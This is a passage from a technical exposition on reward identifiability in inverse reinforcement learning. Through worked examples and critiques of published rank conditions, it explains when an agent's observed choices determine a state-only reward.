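Processing the states in a different order does not change the result. Kang does the same calculation with a graph, drawing an edge between any two states that share a predecessor and checking whether the graph is connected.

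For example, suppose an agent with two buttons moves among five states. In A, the buttons lead to B and C. In B, they lead to C and D, and in C, to A and E. In D and E, both buttons lead to A.

| State considered | Leads to | Classes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | {A} {B} {C} {D} {E} |
| A | B or C | {A} {B, C} {D} {E} |
| B | C or D | {A} {B, C, D} {E} |
| C | A or E | {A, E} {B, C, D} |
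| D | A | {A, E} {B, C, D} |
| E | A | {A, E} {B, C, D} |

Two classes remain, so behaviour in this environment does not identify a state-only reward up to a constant. The agent is in A or B at one step exactly when it is in B, C or D at the next. This holds even though the agent can get from any state to any other and has loops of two steps (A to C to A) and three (A to B to D to A), so after enough steps it could be anywhere.

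A quick count could have shown in advance that the states here are not all linked. A state with d different successors reduces the number of classes by at most d − 1, and the total has to fall from n to 1. With two actions, each state can contribute at most one of the n − 1 merges needed, so at most one state can have both actions lead to the same successor. Here, both D and E do. Kang warns that deterministic systems with little branching "routinely fail the condition", and this count is one reason. Passing the count does not prove that all states are linked, since some merges may join states already in the same class.

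The merging procedure is also easier to run than the rank test. For a grid of 100 cells with four moves, it needs a list of 400 transitions, while the rank test needs a 300-by-100 matrix. It avoids the small estimation errors that make a rank unreliable, because trying each action once in each state reveals its outcome exactly.

In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose a different test. They average the transitions over the agent's choice of action to get a single matrix P, and require P − I to have rank n − 1, where I is the identity matrix. They argue against decomposability using the layout of the junction and the two rooms, with the agent equally likely to wait or to enter either room. All three states are linked, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2, so they conclude that the reward cannot be recovered.

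Whether they are right depends on where the probabilities come from. If the agent has three actions at the junction, one for each destination, the log-odds of its actions there give every difference in value between the destinations, and the reward is identified up to a constant. If chance picks the destination whatever the agent does, its behaviour reveals nothing about those differences. The matrix P can be the same in both cases because it averages over the actions, which removes the comparisons between them. The equation that Zhang and colleagues start from holds for each action separately, so it retains those comparisons.

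Their test can also accept an environment where recovery is impossible. If two states lead only to each other, the agent has no choice of where to go, but P − I still has rank 1, as the test requires. P − I has rank n − 1 whenever there is exactly one group of states that the agent cannot leave and in which it can reach every state from every other. That property concerns paths, like the older meaning of decomposability, and does not ensure that the agent ever chooses between different destinations.

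### How much remains undetermined

The number of link classes also measures how much freedom is left. To change the reward without changing behaviour, choose a number κ for each class and add it to the value of every state in that class. The reward in state s then changes by

Δ(s) = κ(class of s) − γ κ(class that s leads to)

The second term is well defined because all successors of s belong to the same class. No other state-only reward fits the behaviour, since the kernel contains only vectors that are constant on each class.

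Each reward has only one soft value function, so different choices of κ always give different rewards. With m link classes, the rewards that fit the behaviour therefore form a family with exactly m free parameters. One parameter raises κ equally in every class, which only adds a harmless constant to the reward. The other m − 1 change the reward by more than a constant, so a reward that fits the behaviour can still be misleading.

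The number of classes can be anywhere from 1 to n, and it is n when no state offers a choice between destinations.

In the five-state example there are two classes, so one number besides the constant is undetermined. Let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and suppose the agent earns 1 in E and nothing elsewhere. Raising κ by 1 for B, C and D gives a second reward with the same behaviour:

| State | Class | Leads to class | True reward | Change | Second reward |
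|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {A, E} | {B, C, D} | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | {B, C, D} | {B, C, D} | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | {B, C, D} | {A, E} | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | {B, C, D} | {A, E} | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | {A, E} | {A, E} | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under either reward, the agent chooses C over B with probability 0.528 when in A, C over D with probability 0.533 when in B, and E over A with probability 0.616 when in C. In D and E it presses each button half the time. An observer cannot tell whether only E gives reward or C, D and E all give equal reward.

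The change in reward subtracts 0.5 whenever the agent is in A or B and adds 1 whenever it is in B, C or D, so the net change in B is +0.5. An agent in A or B is certain to be in B, C or D one step later, and the 1 it gains there, discounted by one step, exactly offsets the 0.5 it lost. No decision lets the agent gain the 1 without having lost the 0.5 a step earlier, or lose the 0.5 without then gaining the 1, so the change gives it no reason to behave differently. Cao and colleagues describe the general case in the same way. They add c to the reward in states that are only in S0, subtract c/γ in states that are only in S1, and do both in states that are in both sets.

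Even when the full reward cannot be recovered, the observer can still compare the rewards in some states. The difference between the rewards in two states is determined if and only if the states belong to the same class and also lead to the same class, because that is the only case in which every choice of κ changes both rewards by the same amount. Here only C and D meet this condition, so the observer can conclude that they have the same reward but cannot compare any other pair.

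The two rewards lead to different behaviour once the map changes. Suppose one of the buttons in E now leads to B instead of A. An agent with the true reward presses that button with probability 0.50, since A and B are worth almost the same to it. An agent with the second reward presses it with probability 0.62.

The new button also removes the ambiguity, because E now offers a choice between A and B, which merges the two classes. An observer who watches the agent in the altered environment can therefore identify the reward up to a constant. In general, m classes require at least m − 1 new options, since each additional destination can merge at most one pair.

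The observer can still compare some values only through a long chain. To compare D with E in the altered environment, the observer has to compare D with C using the agent's choice in B, C with B using its choice in A, B with A using its choice in E, and A with E using its choice in C. Gleave and Toyer would call D and E 4-step linked. With 1,000 visits to each state, each of the four differences in value has a standard error of about 0.13, and their sum has a standard error of about 0.25. The length of the chain doesn't matter in the theorem, which assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly, but with a finite record, longer chains give less precise comparisons.

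### Staying put

Fu and colleagues mention that a simple way to satisfy the condition is to add a self-transition at every state of an ergodic environment, roughly one where the agent can get from every state to every other. If the agent can choose to stay in s, then s is one of its own successors, so the merging procedure merges it with every other state that s leads to. Every possible move then becomes a link, and because moves connect all the states, links do too.

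This argument requires weaker assumptions than Fu and colleagues make, because links have no direction. Suppose an agent in a one-way corridor can stay in its cell or step forward, and can only stay once it reaches the end. Each cell is linked to the next, so all the cells are linked even though the agent can never go back. If every state has a self-transition, the link classes are the connected components of the transition graph, ignoring the direction of its edges. However, an observer must see the agent choose in every cell, which takes many separate runs because the agent never returns to a cell it has left.

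Linking all the states does not always require a self-transition in each one. In the three-state loop where the agent could stay or go, the option of staying in C could be removed, so that both actions there lead to A. The choice in A would still link A to B, and the choice in B would still link B to C, which is why the equation from C was needed only as a test. If the option of staying in B were also removed, C would be the only state in its class.

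Researchers disagree about how demanding the condition is. *f-IRL* (2020), which presents another method for learning rewards from demonstrations, calls it "mild" and says that all the environments in its experiments can satisfy it. Fu and colleagues say the same of their own environments but do not show the check. Gleave and Toyer call the condition a strong requirement and report that they could not determine whether it holds in standard benchmarks, including Atari games and robot-control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator.

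Much of this disagreement depends on whether the agent can stay where it is. In a maze with a "stay" action, the condition holds as long as the maze is connected. It is harder to establish for a moving robot. The robot's state must include velocity as well as position for the next state to depend only on the current state and action, so the robot can remain in the same state only when it is at rest. Its states might still be linked in some other way, but the argument from self-transitions does not establish this, and it would have to be shown for each task.

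### States that nothing leads to

A state that no action leads to breaks the condition, even if all the other states are linked. The opening position of a board game is often such a state, because play never returns to it. An observer learns from the agent's choices about the states it might enter next, and the opening position is never one of them, so its value appears in none of the equations.

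If no state leads to u, the formula for the ambiguity shows that raising κ for u alone raises the reward in u by the same amount and changes no other reward. For example, if u is the opening position of a game, the agent would play the same way whether u was worth nothing or a thousand points, because it collects that reward before it can act.

If all the other states are linked, the observer can still identify their rewards up to a common constant, and only the reward in u is missing. Kang states that when the states with a predecessor are all linked, the value is determined on those states, and that extending the claim to the whole environment requires every state to have a predecessor. The missing reward matters for predicting behaviour in a new environment only if the agent can return to u there. A game that lets players restart at will would allow this, and the observer could not tell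 from a record of the original game how often the agent would choose to restart.

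## Deterministic environments where recovery fails

The smallest environment where behaviour reveals nothing about a state-only reward has two states, A and B, and every action in one leads to the other. The agent cannot choose its next state, so the link classes are {A} and {B}. It takes every action equally often whatever the reward, so a reward of 1,000 in A produces the same behaviour as a reward of zero everywhere.

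Two classes leave two free numbers, which is as many as there are rewards. To add x to the reward in A and y to the reward in B, raise the soft values by

κ(A) = (x + γy)/(1 − γ²) and κ(B) = (y + γx)/(1 − γ²)

Then κ(A) − γκ(B) = x and κ(B) − γκ(A) = y, which satisfies the formula for the change in reward. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward in A alone raises the values of A and B by 5.26 and 4.74. The agent collects the extra 1 on every second step however it acts, so it has no reason to act differently.

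Gleave and Toyer use this pair of states as their first example of an environment that is not decomposable, and note that adding self-transitions in both states would make it decomposable. A self-transition in one state is enough. If the agent can stay in A, then A leads to both A and B, and the agent's choice there depends on how their values compare.

### The checkerboard grid

The same thing happens on a much larger grid where an agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and can never stay where it is. At the edge, a move into the wall sends the agent one square the other way. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes colour, so all the moves from a given square lead to the same colour. Two squares of the same colour are linked whenever they share a neighbour, and chains of these links join all the squares of that colour. The link classes are therefore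 the black squares and the white squares. Gleave and Toyer describe the same pattern.

Adding c to the reward of every black square and −γc to the reward of every white one doesn't change the agent's behaviour. An agent on a white square loses γc, then gains c one step later, which is worth γc after discounting. These changes cancel over every such pair of steps, so the value of each white square stays the same and the value of each black square rises by c. Because the agent always moves to a square of the other colour, all the squares it can choose between change in value by the same amount, and it chooses each with the same probability as before.

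The formula for the alternating pair applies here too, with "black" and "white" in place of A and B. The observer could add any number to the rewards of all the black squares and any other number to those of all the white ones, so a black square's reward cannot be compared with a white square's. The rewards of two black squares can still be compared, because both squares belong to the same class and lead to the same class.

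Watching the agent on other boards would not help if every move on them also changes the colour. The agent would still spend alternate steps on black, so the same change in reward would be undetectable on all of those boards, at every discount factor. Rolland and colleagues call a variable like colour exogenous, meaning that its next value depends only on its present value, as with the rain in the earlier example.

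Many gridworlds avoid this problem because, by the usual convention, an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. A square where this can happen leads both to itself and to a neighbour of the other colour, so one such square is enough to merge the two classes. Gleave and Toyer's example rules this out by requiring every action to move the agent to an adjacent square. Their remedy is to add a "stay" action, which merges the classes in the same way.

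Every comparison between black and white then depends on the choices observed in that one square. Suppose the agent visits each of 100 squares equally often and, in this one, chooses each of its four moves about equally often, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. After 100,000 steps, the observer has seen about 1,000 choices in that square. The estimated difference in value between the square and one of its neighbours has a standard error of about 0.1, and that uncertainty carries over to every black-white comparison.

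### Adding a jump

The ambiguity does no harm until someone changes the moves. A single row of four squares is enough to show what can go wrong. The agent can move left or right, and at either end both moves lead to the only neighbour. It earns 2 in square 4 and nothing elsewhere, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. Taking c = 2 gives a second reward:

| Square | Colour | True reward | Value | Change in reward | Second reward | Value |
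|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0 | 1.51 | 2 | 2 | 3.51 |
| 2 | White | 0 | 1.63 | −1 | −1 | 1.63 |
| 3 | Black | 0 | 2.19 | 2 | 2 | 4.19 |
| 4 | White | 2 | 3.79 | −1 | 1 | 3.79 |

In square 3, the agent chooses between squares 2 and 4, whose values are the same under both rewards. The log-odds of going right are 0.5 × (3.79 − 1.63) = 1.08, or a probability of 0.746. In square 2, it chooses between squares 1 and 3, whose values have both risen by 2, so it goes right with probability 0.584 under both rewards. No amount of data on the agent's behaviour could therefore distinguish the two rewards.

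Next, give the agent a third action, a jump of two squares, which takes it from 1 to 3 or back, and from 2 to 4 or back. Solving the equations again gives these probabilities in square 3:

| Move from square 3 | Leads to | Original moves, either reward | With the jump, true reward | With the jump, second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 0.254 | 0.240 | 0.143 |
| Right | 4 | 0.746 | 0.555 | 0.364 |
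| Jump | 1 | not available | 0.204 | 0.493 |

An agent with the true reward still usually steps right, onto the rewarded square, while an agent with the second reward usually jumps the other way. The bonus on black squares was harmless only because the agent had to pass through a white square, and take the penalty there, before it could collect the bonus again. The jump lets it move from one black square to another without the penalty.

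With the original moves, the agent spends 32 per cent of its time in square 4 under either reward. With the jump, it still spends 32 per cent of its time there under the true reward, but only 19 per cent under the second reward.

If c is instead large and negative, the agent avoids black squares and jumps back and forth between squares 2 and 4. It then spends about half its time in square 4, more than an agent with the true reward would, but only because square 4 happens to be white. The observer has no evidence about the size or sign of c.

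### Cycles of two and three steps

Recovery can fail even in environments that, unlike the pair and the grid, have no fixed rhythm. The five-state example in the previous section was one, and three states are enough. From A the agent can go to B or C. From B it can only go to A, and from C it can only go to B. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it can return to A in two steps (through B) or in three (through C and then B). Since 2 and 3 share no factor greater than 1, the environment has no fixed rhythm.

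Yet only A offers a choice. That choice links B with C, and nothing links either of them with A, so the classes are {A} and {B, C}. Raising κ by 1 for A alone gives the invisible change:

| State | Class | Leads to class | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | {A} | {B, C} | 1 |
| B | {B, C} | {A} | −γ |
| C | {B, C} | {B, C} | 0 |

The agent reaches A only from B, and B leads only to A. Whenever the agent passes through B, it loses γ and then gains 1 a step later, which cancels the loss after discounting. The values of B and C therefore stay the same, and the agent's only choice is between those two states.

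Applying the change in reverse turns an agent that earns 1 in A and nothing elsewhere into one that earns γ in B and nothing elsewhere. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, both agents go from A to B with probability 0.54. If the agents could also stay in B, the one rewarded there would usually stay, and the other would usually leave for A.

Cao and colleagues use this graph as an example where an observer can recover the reward if the task ends at a known time. If the task is discounted and never ends, the observer cannot compare the rewards of any two states in the graph.

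Larger versions can leave more of the reward undetermined. Consider a one-way ring of 100 states in which the agent can skip one state at a single point. The loop takes either 100 or 99 steps, which have no common factor greater than 1, and the agent can still reach every state. But the agent has only one choice, which links two states. This leaves 99 link classes, so behaviour determines only one combination of the 100 state rewards and leaves 99 degrees of freedom.

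### Start states

If play never returns to the opening position of a game, that position is the only member of its class, and its reward can take any value without affecting the agent's choices. Letting play return there does not help if the agent cannot choose whether to return.

Suppose a game starts in S, where the agent chooses between A and B. In A it can stay or go to B. In B it can go back to A or finish the game in E, and from E the game restarts automatically in S. The choices in S, A and B link A, B and E with one another. They do not link S to any other state, because only E leads to S and E leads nowhere else. Adding 1 to the reward in S and subtracting γ from the reward in E therefore leaves behaviour unchanged. The agent receives the extra 1 one step after E, so discounting reduces it to γ, which cancels the subtraction and leaves the value of E unchanged. In the first game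 the agent receives the extra 1 without having passed through E, but this does not affect its choices because it always starts in S.

Adding the restart made every state reachable from every other, but left two free parameters, the same number as if E led back to A instead. It only changed which rewards the observer cannot tell apart. The restart links S with the other states only if the agent can decline it. If one button in E leads to S and another leads to A, the agent's choice between them shows how it values S relative to A, and one class remains.

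### Trees

Now suppose the agent moves down a branching tree. At the root it chooses between L and R, from L it goes to L1 or L2, and from R it goes to R1 or R2. These last four states are the leaves, and each leads back to the root. Every state except the root has exactly one predecessor, so it can be linked only with that predecessor's other successors. The classes are {root}, {L, R}, {L1, L2} and {R1, R2}.

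Adding 1 to the rewards of L1 and L2 and subtracting γ from the reward of L changes the reward without changing behaviour. An agent that enters L loses γ but is certain to gain 1 on the next step, which is worth γ after discounting, so the value of L relative to R is unchanged. The choice between L1 and L2 is also unchanged, because both rewards rise by the same amount. The observer therefore cannot tell whether the agent chooses L for its own reward or for the rewards that follow.

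The number of free parameters is at least half the number of states, however deep the tree is. A tree with ten levels of two-way choices below the root has 2,047 states, of which 1,023 offer a choice. The observer learns one difference in value from each choice, which leaves 1,024 classes and as many free parameters.

In some games only the final outcome matters. If the observer knows this, they know that the rewards at the root, L and R are zero, so the invisible change must be zero in those three states. κ must then be equal in {L1, L2} and {R1, R2}, so the rewards of all four leaves can change only by the same amount. The observer can therefore compare any two outcomes, including ones on different branches.

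Trees can also result from how a modeller defines the states of a task. The next state must depend only on the current state and action, and one way to guarantee this is to include the full history in each state. Each history has only one predecessor, the same history without its last step, so the states form a tree. In a grid, for example, two routes to the same square now lead to different states. If the reward is known to depend only on the current square, the observer can ignore the histories and apply the condition to the original grid. But if the reward may depend on the whole history, the observer cannot recover most of it.

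### Reachability, aperiodicity and links

Decomposability is easy to confuse with two other properties of a transition graph, reachability and aperiodicity. Reachability here means that the agent can get from every state to every other. Aperiodicity means that the lengths of all the graph's cycles have no common factor greater than 1.

| Environment | Every state reachable from every other | Largest common factor of cycle lengths | Link classes |
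|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating pair | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Grid without bumps | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Grid with one bump | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Three-state graph | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Game with automatic restart | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Tree with two levels of choices | Yes | 3 | 4 |
| One-way corridor where the agent can also stay | No | 1 | 1 |

The corridor shows that reachability is not necessary, and the three-state graph shows that it is not sufficient, even together with aperiodicity.

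Reachability still matters for collecting data, because it lets one long record cover every state, whereas the corridor takes many separate runs. Once the observer knows the whole policy, only links matter, because a path the agent is forced to follow gives no information about how it values the states along the way.

The two requirements can interact. A wall bump in a corner of the grid links the black and white squares only if the observer has seen the agent in that corner. Otherwise, the ambiguity is the same as it would be without the wall.

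Kang lists systems with "disconnected recurrent classes", separate groups of states that the agent never leaves once it has entered them, among those that routinely fail the condition. Such groups do not always prevent recovery. In the junction example, each of the two rooms is such a group, and the agent's choice at the junction is enough to compare them. If the agent instead starts in one of the rooms and never chooses between them, the rooms cannot be compared however long the agent is observed.

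Aperiodicity is closer to what is needed. Suppose the agent can reach every state from every other, but every cycle's length is a multiple of some number d greater than 1. The states then fall into d groups that the agent visits in a fixed order. Each state's successors all lie in the same group, so links never cross between groups and there are at least d link classes. Cao and colleagues use this argument to show that periodic environments prevent recovery in tasks of fixed length, and it also applies here. For example, if the state includes the hour of the day and each step takes an hour, there are at least 24 classes, and an observer cannot tell whether the agent prefers mornings to evenings.

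So when every state is reachable, aperiodicity is necessary for recovery. It is also sufficient if the agent can undo every move in one step. If the agent can move from x to y and then to z, it can also move from y back to x. Since y leads to both x and z, those two states are linked. Any two states joined by a path with an even number of moves are therefore linked. If there is also a cycle with an odd number of moves, the agent can turn an odd path into an even one by making a detour to the cycle, going round it once and coming back, so all the states are linked.

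Chess pieces on an empty board illustrate the rule because they can reverse any move. A king can reach every square and can return to its starting square in either two or three moves, so all its squares are linked. A knight can also reach every square, but it lands on the opposite colour with every move, so its squares form two classes. A bishop's squares also form two classes, because it never leaves the colour it starts on.

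Aperiodicity and decomposability differ only when some moves are one-way, and this affects some practical advice. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) prove that for deterministic tasks with a known end, if every state is reachable from every other and the task is long enough, aperiodicity is necessary and sufficient for recovery. They imagine a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze containing cheese, scents and traps. They recommend letting the mouse stay still, since being able to do so in just one place makes the graph aperiodic.

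In a maze where the mouse can always turn round, the advice also works for a discounted task without an end, as long as the reward depends only on the state. It may fail if the maze has one-way doors. Suppose the mouse can stay in chamber A or go to B, but from B it must go to C, and from C back to A. The classes are {A, B} and {C}. A mouse that values C at 1 and the other chambers at 0 behaves exactly like one that values B at γ and the others at 0, so the experimenter could not tell whether B or C attracts it.

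Physics simulators raise the same difficulty. Kim and colleagues count MuJoCo among the environments where every state is reachable, and think it reasonable to expect a resting state in which a body stays still if it applies no force. That would be enough for aperiodicity. But a moving body usually cannot undo its last step, so one resting state does not guarantee that all the other states are linked.

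## Random transitions and the need for varied actions

In a deterministic environment, an agent that chooses between two buttons is choosing between two states, so its log-odds give the difference between their values. When outcomes are random, each button offers several possible next states, and the log-odds give only the difference between two averages:

λ (log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)) = γ (expected v after a − expected v after b)

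Two linked states can both follow some other state, but the agent may not be able to make one more likely at the expense of the other. The extreme case is the one-action world of Cao and colleagues, where all the states are linked but all n values are free. Adding actions with the same transition probabilities as the first would not change this.

Links are still necessary when transitions are random, because a score that is constant on each link class still has the same expected value after every action. But a single link class no longer guarantees that the observer can recover the reward.

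### An invisible third state

Suppose an agent moves among three states, A, B and C. It has two buttons, which work the same way in every state:

| Button | Chance of A next | Chance of B next | Chance of C next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

All three states are linked, since either button can lead to any of them. Subtracting the second row from the first gives (1/4, −1/4, 0). A vector in the kernel must therefore have equal entries for A and B, but its entry for C can be anything.

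The current state does not affect where the agent goes next, so two states differ in value only by their rewards. The log-odds of button 1 against button 2 are then γ(r(A) − r(B))/(4λ). If γ = 0.9, λ = 1, r(A) = 4 and r(B) = 0, the log-odds are 0.9 and the agent presses button 1 with probability 0.711. The reward in C does not appear in the formula because the agent spends a quarter of its steps there whatever it does, so that reward adds the same amount to the expected total of every policy.

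This matters if someone replaces button 2 with one that leads to A, B and C with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The agent must now weigh A against C. It presses button 1 with probability 0.095 if C is worth 14, and with probability 0.905 if C is worth −6. These two agents behaved identically under the original buttons.

If the agent has the new button as well as the original two, the observer can recover all the rewards up to a constant. Suppose C is worth 2. The agent then presses the three buttons with probabilities 0.489, 0.199 and 0.312. The log-odds of button 3 against button 2 are 0.45. Dividing by 0.9 × 1/4 gives 2, so C is worth 2 more than B. Comparing buttons 1 and 2 shows, as before, that A is worth 4 more than B.

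The third button could make C less likely instead. If κ equals x in A and B and y in C, κ's expected next value is x + (y − x) times the chance of C. So x and y must be equal if any button gives C a chance other than 1/4, even if the agent has that button in only one state. A small change in the chance would give a poor estimate, though. If the third button raised the chance of C from 0.25 to 0.26 instead of 0.50, the same error in the log-odds would distort C's estimated value 25 times as much.

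### A safe option and a gamble

Recovery can also fail when the agent's choices change the chance of reaching every state. Suppose the states are Low, Middle and High, and the agent has the same two buttons in each. The safe button always leads to Middle, and the gamble leads to Low or High with equal probability.

The log-odds of the gamble are γ/λ times the amount by which the average of r(Low) and r(High) exceeds r(Middle). An agent with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in Low, Middle and High presses each button half the time, and so does an agent with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The observer can tell whether the agent gains or loses on average by gambling, but not which of the two outcomes it prefers.

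Kang warns about this situation, in which two different distributions give some non-constant score the same average. Here, any score that rises in equal steps from Low to High has the same average under both distributions. In a deterministic environment, an agent with the same three destinations would reveal more, because it would be choosing between individual destinations.

### Variables the agent cannot influence

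In the three-state example with two buttons, the chance of being in C at the next step is always 1/4, so the agent's actions do not affect whether it is in C. This makes being in C an exogenous variable in the sense of Rolland and colleagues, like the weather or the colour of a square in the earlier examples. Such a variable can still influence everything else. For example, rain can flood a road and change where the agent's actions lead.

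Any reward that depends only on an exogenous variable is invisible. Let E be the matrix of transition probabilities between the variable's values, and let b be any reward that depends on the variable alone. Because γ is below 1, the equation

κ − γEκ = b

always has a solution κ. This κ also depends only on the variable, so its expected next value is the same for every action. Adding b to the agent's reward therefore adds κ to its soft values and leaves its choices unchanged. If the variable has m possible values, at least m numbers remain free, one of which is the harmless constant.

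The same argument explains why Rolland and colleagues' negative result holds for any number of environments. The matrix E and the discount factor can differ between environments, but the equation has a solution for the same b in each one, so the added reward cannot be detected from behaviour in any of them.

Checking links reveals an exogenous variable that follows a fixed schedule, as a square's colour and the hour of the day did, but it can miss one that changes at random. If either rain or sunshine can follow today's weather, rainy and sunny states share a predecessor, so they are linked even though the agent has no control over which occurs.

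For the same reason, accidental pauses do not solve the problem of the checkerboard grid. Suppose every attempted move on the grid without wall bumps has a 10 per cent chance of leaving the agent where it is. Each square can then follow itself, so all the squares are linked and the agent no longer alternates strictly between black and white. But the colour changes with probability 0.9 whichever move the agent attempts, so the observer still cannot compare the rewards of black and white squares. A "stay" action solves the problem because the agent chooses when to use it.

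Exogenous variables can also hide rewards that depend partly on things the agent controls. Suppose an agent decides each evening whether to spend the next day at the beach or at home, without knowing what the weather will be. The state records the current place and weather. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and let the beach be worth 2 more than home in sunshine and 1 less in rain.

If each day is sunny with probability one half, independently of the day before, the beach is worth 0.5 more than home on average. The agent chooses it with probability 0.611 every day. An agent that values the beach at 0.5 more than home in any weather behaves identically, so the observer cannot tell that the first agent dislikes a wet beach.

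Now suppose that tomorrow's weather matches today's with probability 0.8. The agent that dislikes a wet beach chooses the beach with probability 0.779 after a sunny day and 0.411 after a rainy one. These two probabilities give two equations, which determine the advantage of the beach in each kind of weather. The observer still cannot tell whether the agent prefers sunny days to rainy ones in general, because the agent cannot choose the weather.

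Rolland and colleagues list inventory control, wildfire management and stock prices among the problems with exogenous variables. The missing part of the reward does no harm in a new environment as long as the variable remains outside the agent's control. It matters if the agent gains some influence over the variable, for example if a firm that used to take customer demand as given starts to advertise. Records from before the change would not show how much the firm valued high demand.

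### When links are enough again

Cao and colleagues' Corollary 4, used earlier for deterministic environments, also covers random ones in which the agent has enough different actions. The condition applies to each state s separately:

rank of {T(·|s,a) for all actions a} = number of states that can follow s

The left side counts the actions whose next-state probabilities are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. If an environment meets this condition everywhere and some state-only reward fits a soft-optimal agent's behaviour, the behaviour identifies that reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked.

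Suppose x and y can both follow s. Under the rank condition, we can find weights c(a), some of them negative, for which the sum Σ c(a) T(·|s,a) equals 1 at x, −1 at y and 0 everywhere else. The weights add up to zero, because each action's probabilities add up to one. Applying them to the log-probabilities removes everything that does not depend on the action and leaves

λ Σ c(a) log π(a|s) = γ (v(x) − v(y))

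The observer can therefore calculate the difference in value between two individual outcomes, even though the agent cannot guarantee either one. Each link again gives one difference in value, and the rest of the proof is the same as for deterministic transitions.

If only two states can follow s, two actions are enough as long as they lead to those states with different probabilities. For example, if one action leads to x with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.4, and both otherwise lead to y, the log-odds of choosing the first action over the second are 0.3γ(v(x) − v(y))/λ. In the three-state example, each state has three possible successors. The original two buttons could give a rank of at most 2, and adding the third raised it to 3.

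The corollary as stated requires either deterministic transitions or enough linearly independent actions, but the first condition is a special case of the second. If every action has one certain outcome, actions with different outcomes are linearly independent, so the number of independent actions always equals the number of possible successors.

### Recovery with fewer actions

The condition on actions guarantees that links are enough, but the observer can often recover the reward without it. The grid with accidental pauses shows this if we let walls block the agent, so that a move into a wall leaves it where it is. A square away from the edge has five possible successors, namely itself and its four neighbours. With only four moves, the condition fails there. Yet if D(a) is the transition matrix of move a without the pauses and I is the identity matrix, the actual transitions are

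T(a) = 0.9 D(a) + 0.1 I

The last term is the same for every move, so it cancels when we compare two moves. Each difference is 0.9 times what it would be without the pauses, which leaves the kernel unchanged. Since wall bumps made recovery possible on the original grid, recovery is also possible here.

This works for any disturbance whose probability and effect don't depend on the action. For example, if the agent occasionally jumps to a random square whatever it does, we should ignore these jumps and apply the link test to the remaining deterministic moves. Including the jumps would link every pair of states, even in environments where the agent has no choice of destination.

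In environments where every state can lead to every other, two actions are usually enough. With 100 states, Corollary 4 would require 100 independent actions in each state. But two actions give one equation per state, or 100 in total, and there are only 99 unknown differences in value. If 99 of the equations are linearly independent, they determine all the differences.

The rank of T(a) − T(a0) falls below n − 1 only if the transition probabilities satisfy certain polynomial equations. These equations do not hold, for example, in a loop of n states where the agent can stay or go and random jumps can lead anywhere. Since the equations do not hold everywhere, the environments that satisfy them have zero volume among all possible pairs of transition matrices. Two matrices drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore meet the kernel condition with probability one.

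The three-state example failed because its two buttons worked the same way in every state, so all three equations were the same. Suppose we leave the buttons unchanged in A and C, but change them in B so that button 1 leads to A, B and C with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and button 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The choice in A still compares A with B, but the choice in B now compares B with C, so two buttons are enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

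Real environments have regularities that randomly drawn ones usually lack. Most states in a maze have only a few possible successors, actions often have the same effects in many states, and the agent may have no control over demand or the weather. These regularities can make some of the equations redundant, so an environment's actual transitions have to be checked even if almost all imaginable environments would pass.

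### Large and continuous state spaces

A position on a line or a robot's joint angles can take infinitely many values, so the kernel condition cannot be written as the rank of a finite matrix. Kang's version applies to these cases too. It requires that constants be the only bounded functions of the state whose expected next value never depends on the action. Kang calls this a completeness condition on the transitions. (In statistics, a family of distributions is complete if the only function whose average is zero under all of them is zero itself.)

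The condition can fail even if random noise makes every state reachable in one step. Suppose an agent on an endless straight line can stay where it is or move exactly one metre in either direction, after which a normally distributed error shifts its position. The error can be of any size, so the agent can reach any position in one step. But only the error changes the agent's distance past the last whole-metre mark. This distance is an exogenous variable, so a reward that depends on it alone does not affect the agent's choices.

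The "stay" action was enough to remove the ambiguity in the checkerboard grid, but not here. It removes patterns that repeat every two metres but not every metre, and leaves those that repeat every metre. Adding a step of half a metre would leave the patterns that repeat every half metre. Adding a step of √2 metres would remove the ambiguity, because only a constant repeats both every metre and every √2 metres. Letting the agent choose a step of any length would also remove it.

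A better model of the transitions cannot make up for actions that are too similar. Kang makes this point about variants of AIRL that replace the value of the observed next state with a learned estimate of its expected value. This change makes the method match the equations for random transitions, but those equations still have several solutions unless the completeness condition holds.

### A test based on averaged transitions

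Zhang and colleagues propose a different condition, the rank test on P − I discussed earlier, where P contains the transition probabilities averaged over the agent's choices. Their derivation starts from the same equations as the kernel condition. Suppose a method recovers the reward r + b instead of the true state-only reward r, and the action values under the two rewards differ by f(s). Then for every action a,

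b(s) = γ Σ T(s'|s,a) f(s') − f(s)

Zhang and colleagues average this over the agent's policy, which gives b = (γP − I)f. They then consider the equation (γP − I)f = 0. If γP − I has rank n − 1, the solutions have one free parameter and approach the constant vectors as γ approaches 1. They conclude that f is constant, which makes b constant too, and therefore require P − I to have rank n − 1.

A later paper, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), keeps this derivation and describes the condition as necessary and sufficient. It also describes an agent that always takes the best action. For such an agent, two rewards can produce the same policy even if their action values differ by more than a function of the state, because lowering the value of an action the agent never takes doesn't change its policy. The starting equation holds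 for a soft-optimal agent, so that is the fairer case for judging the rest of the argument.

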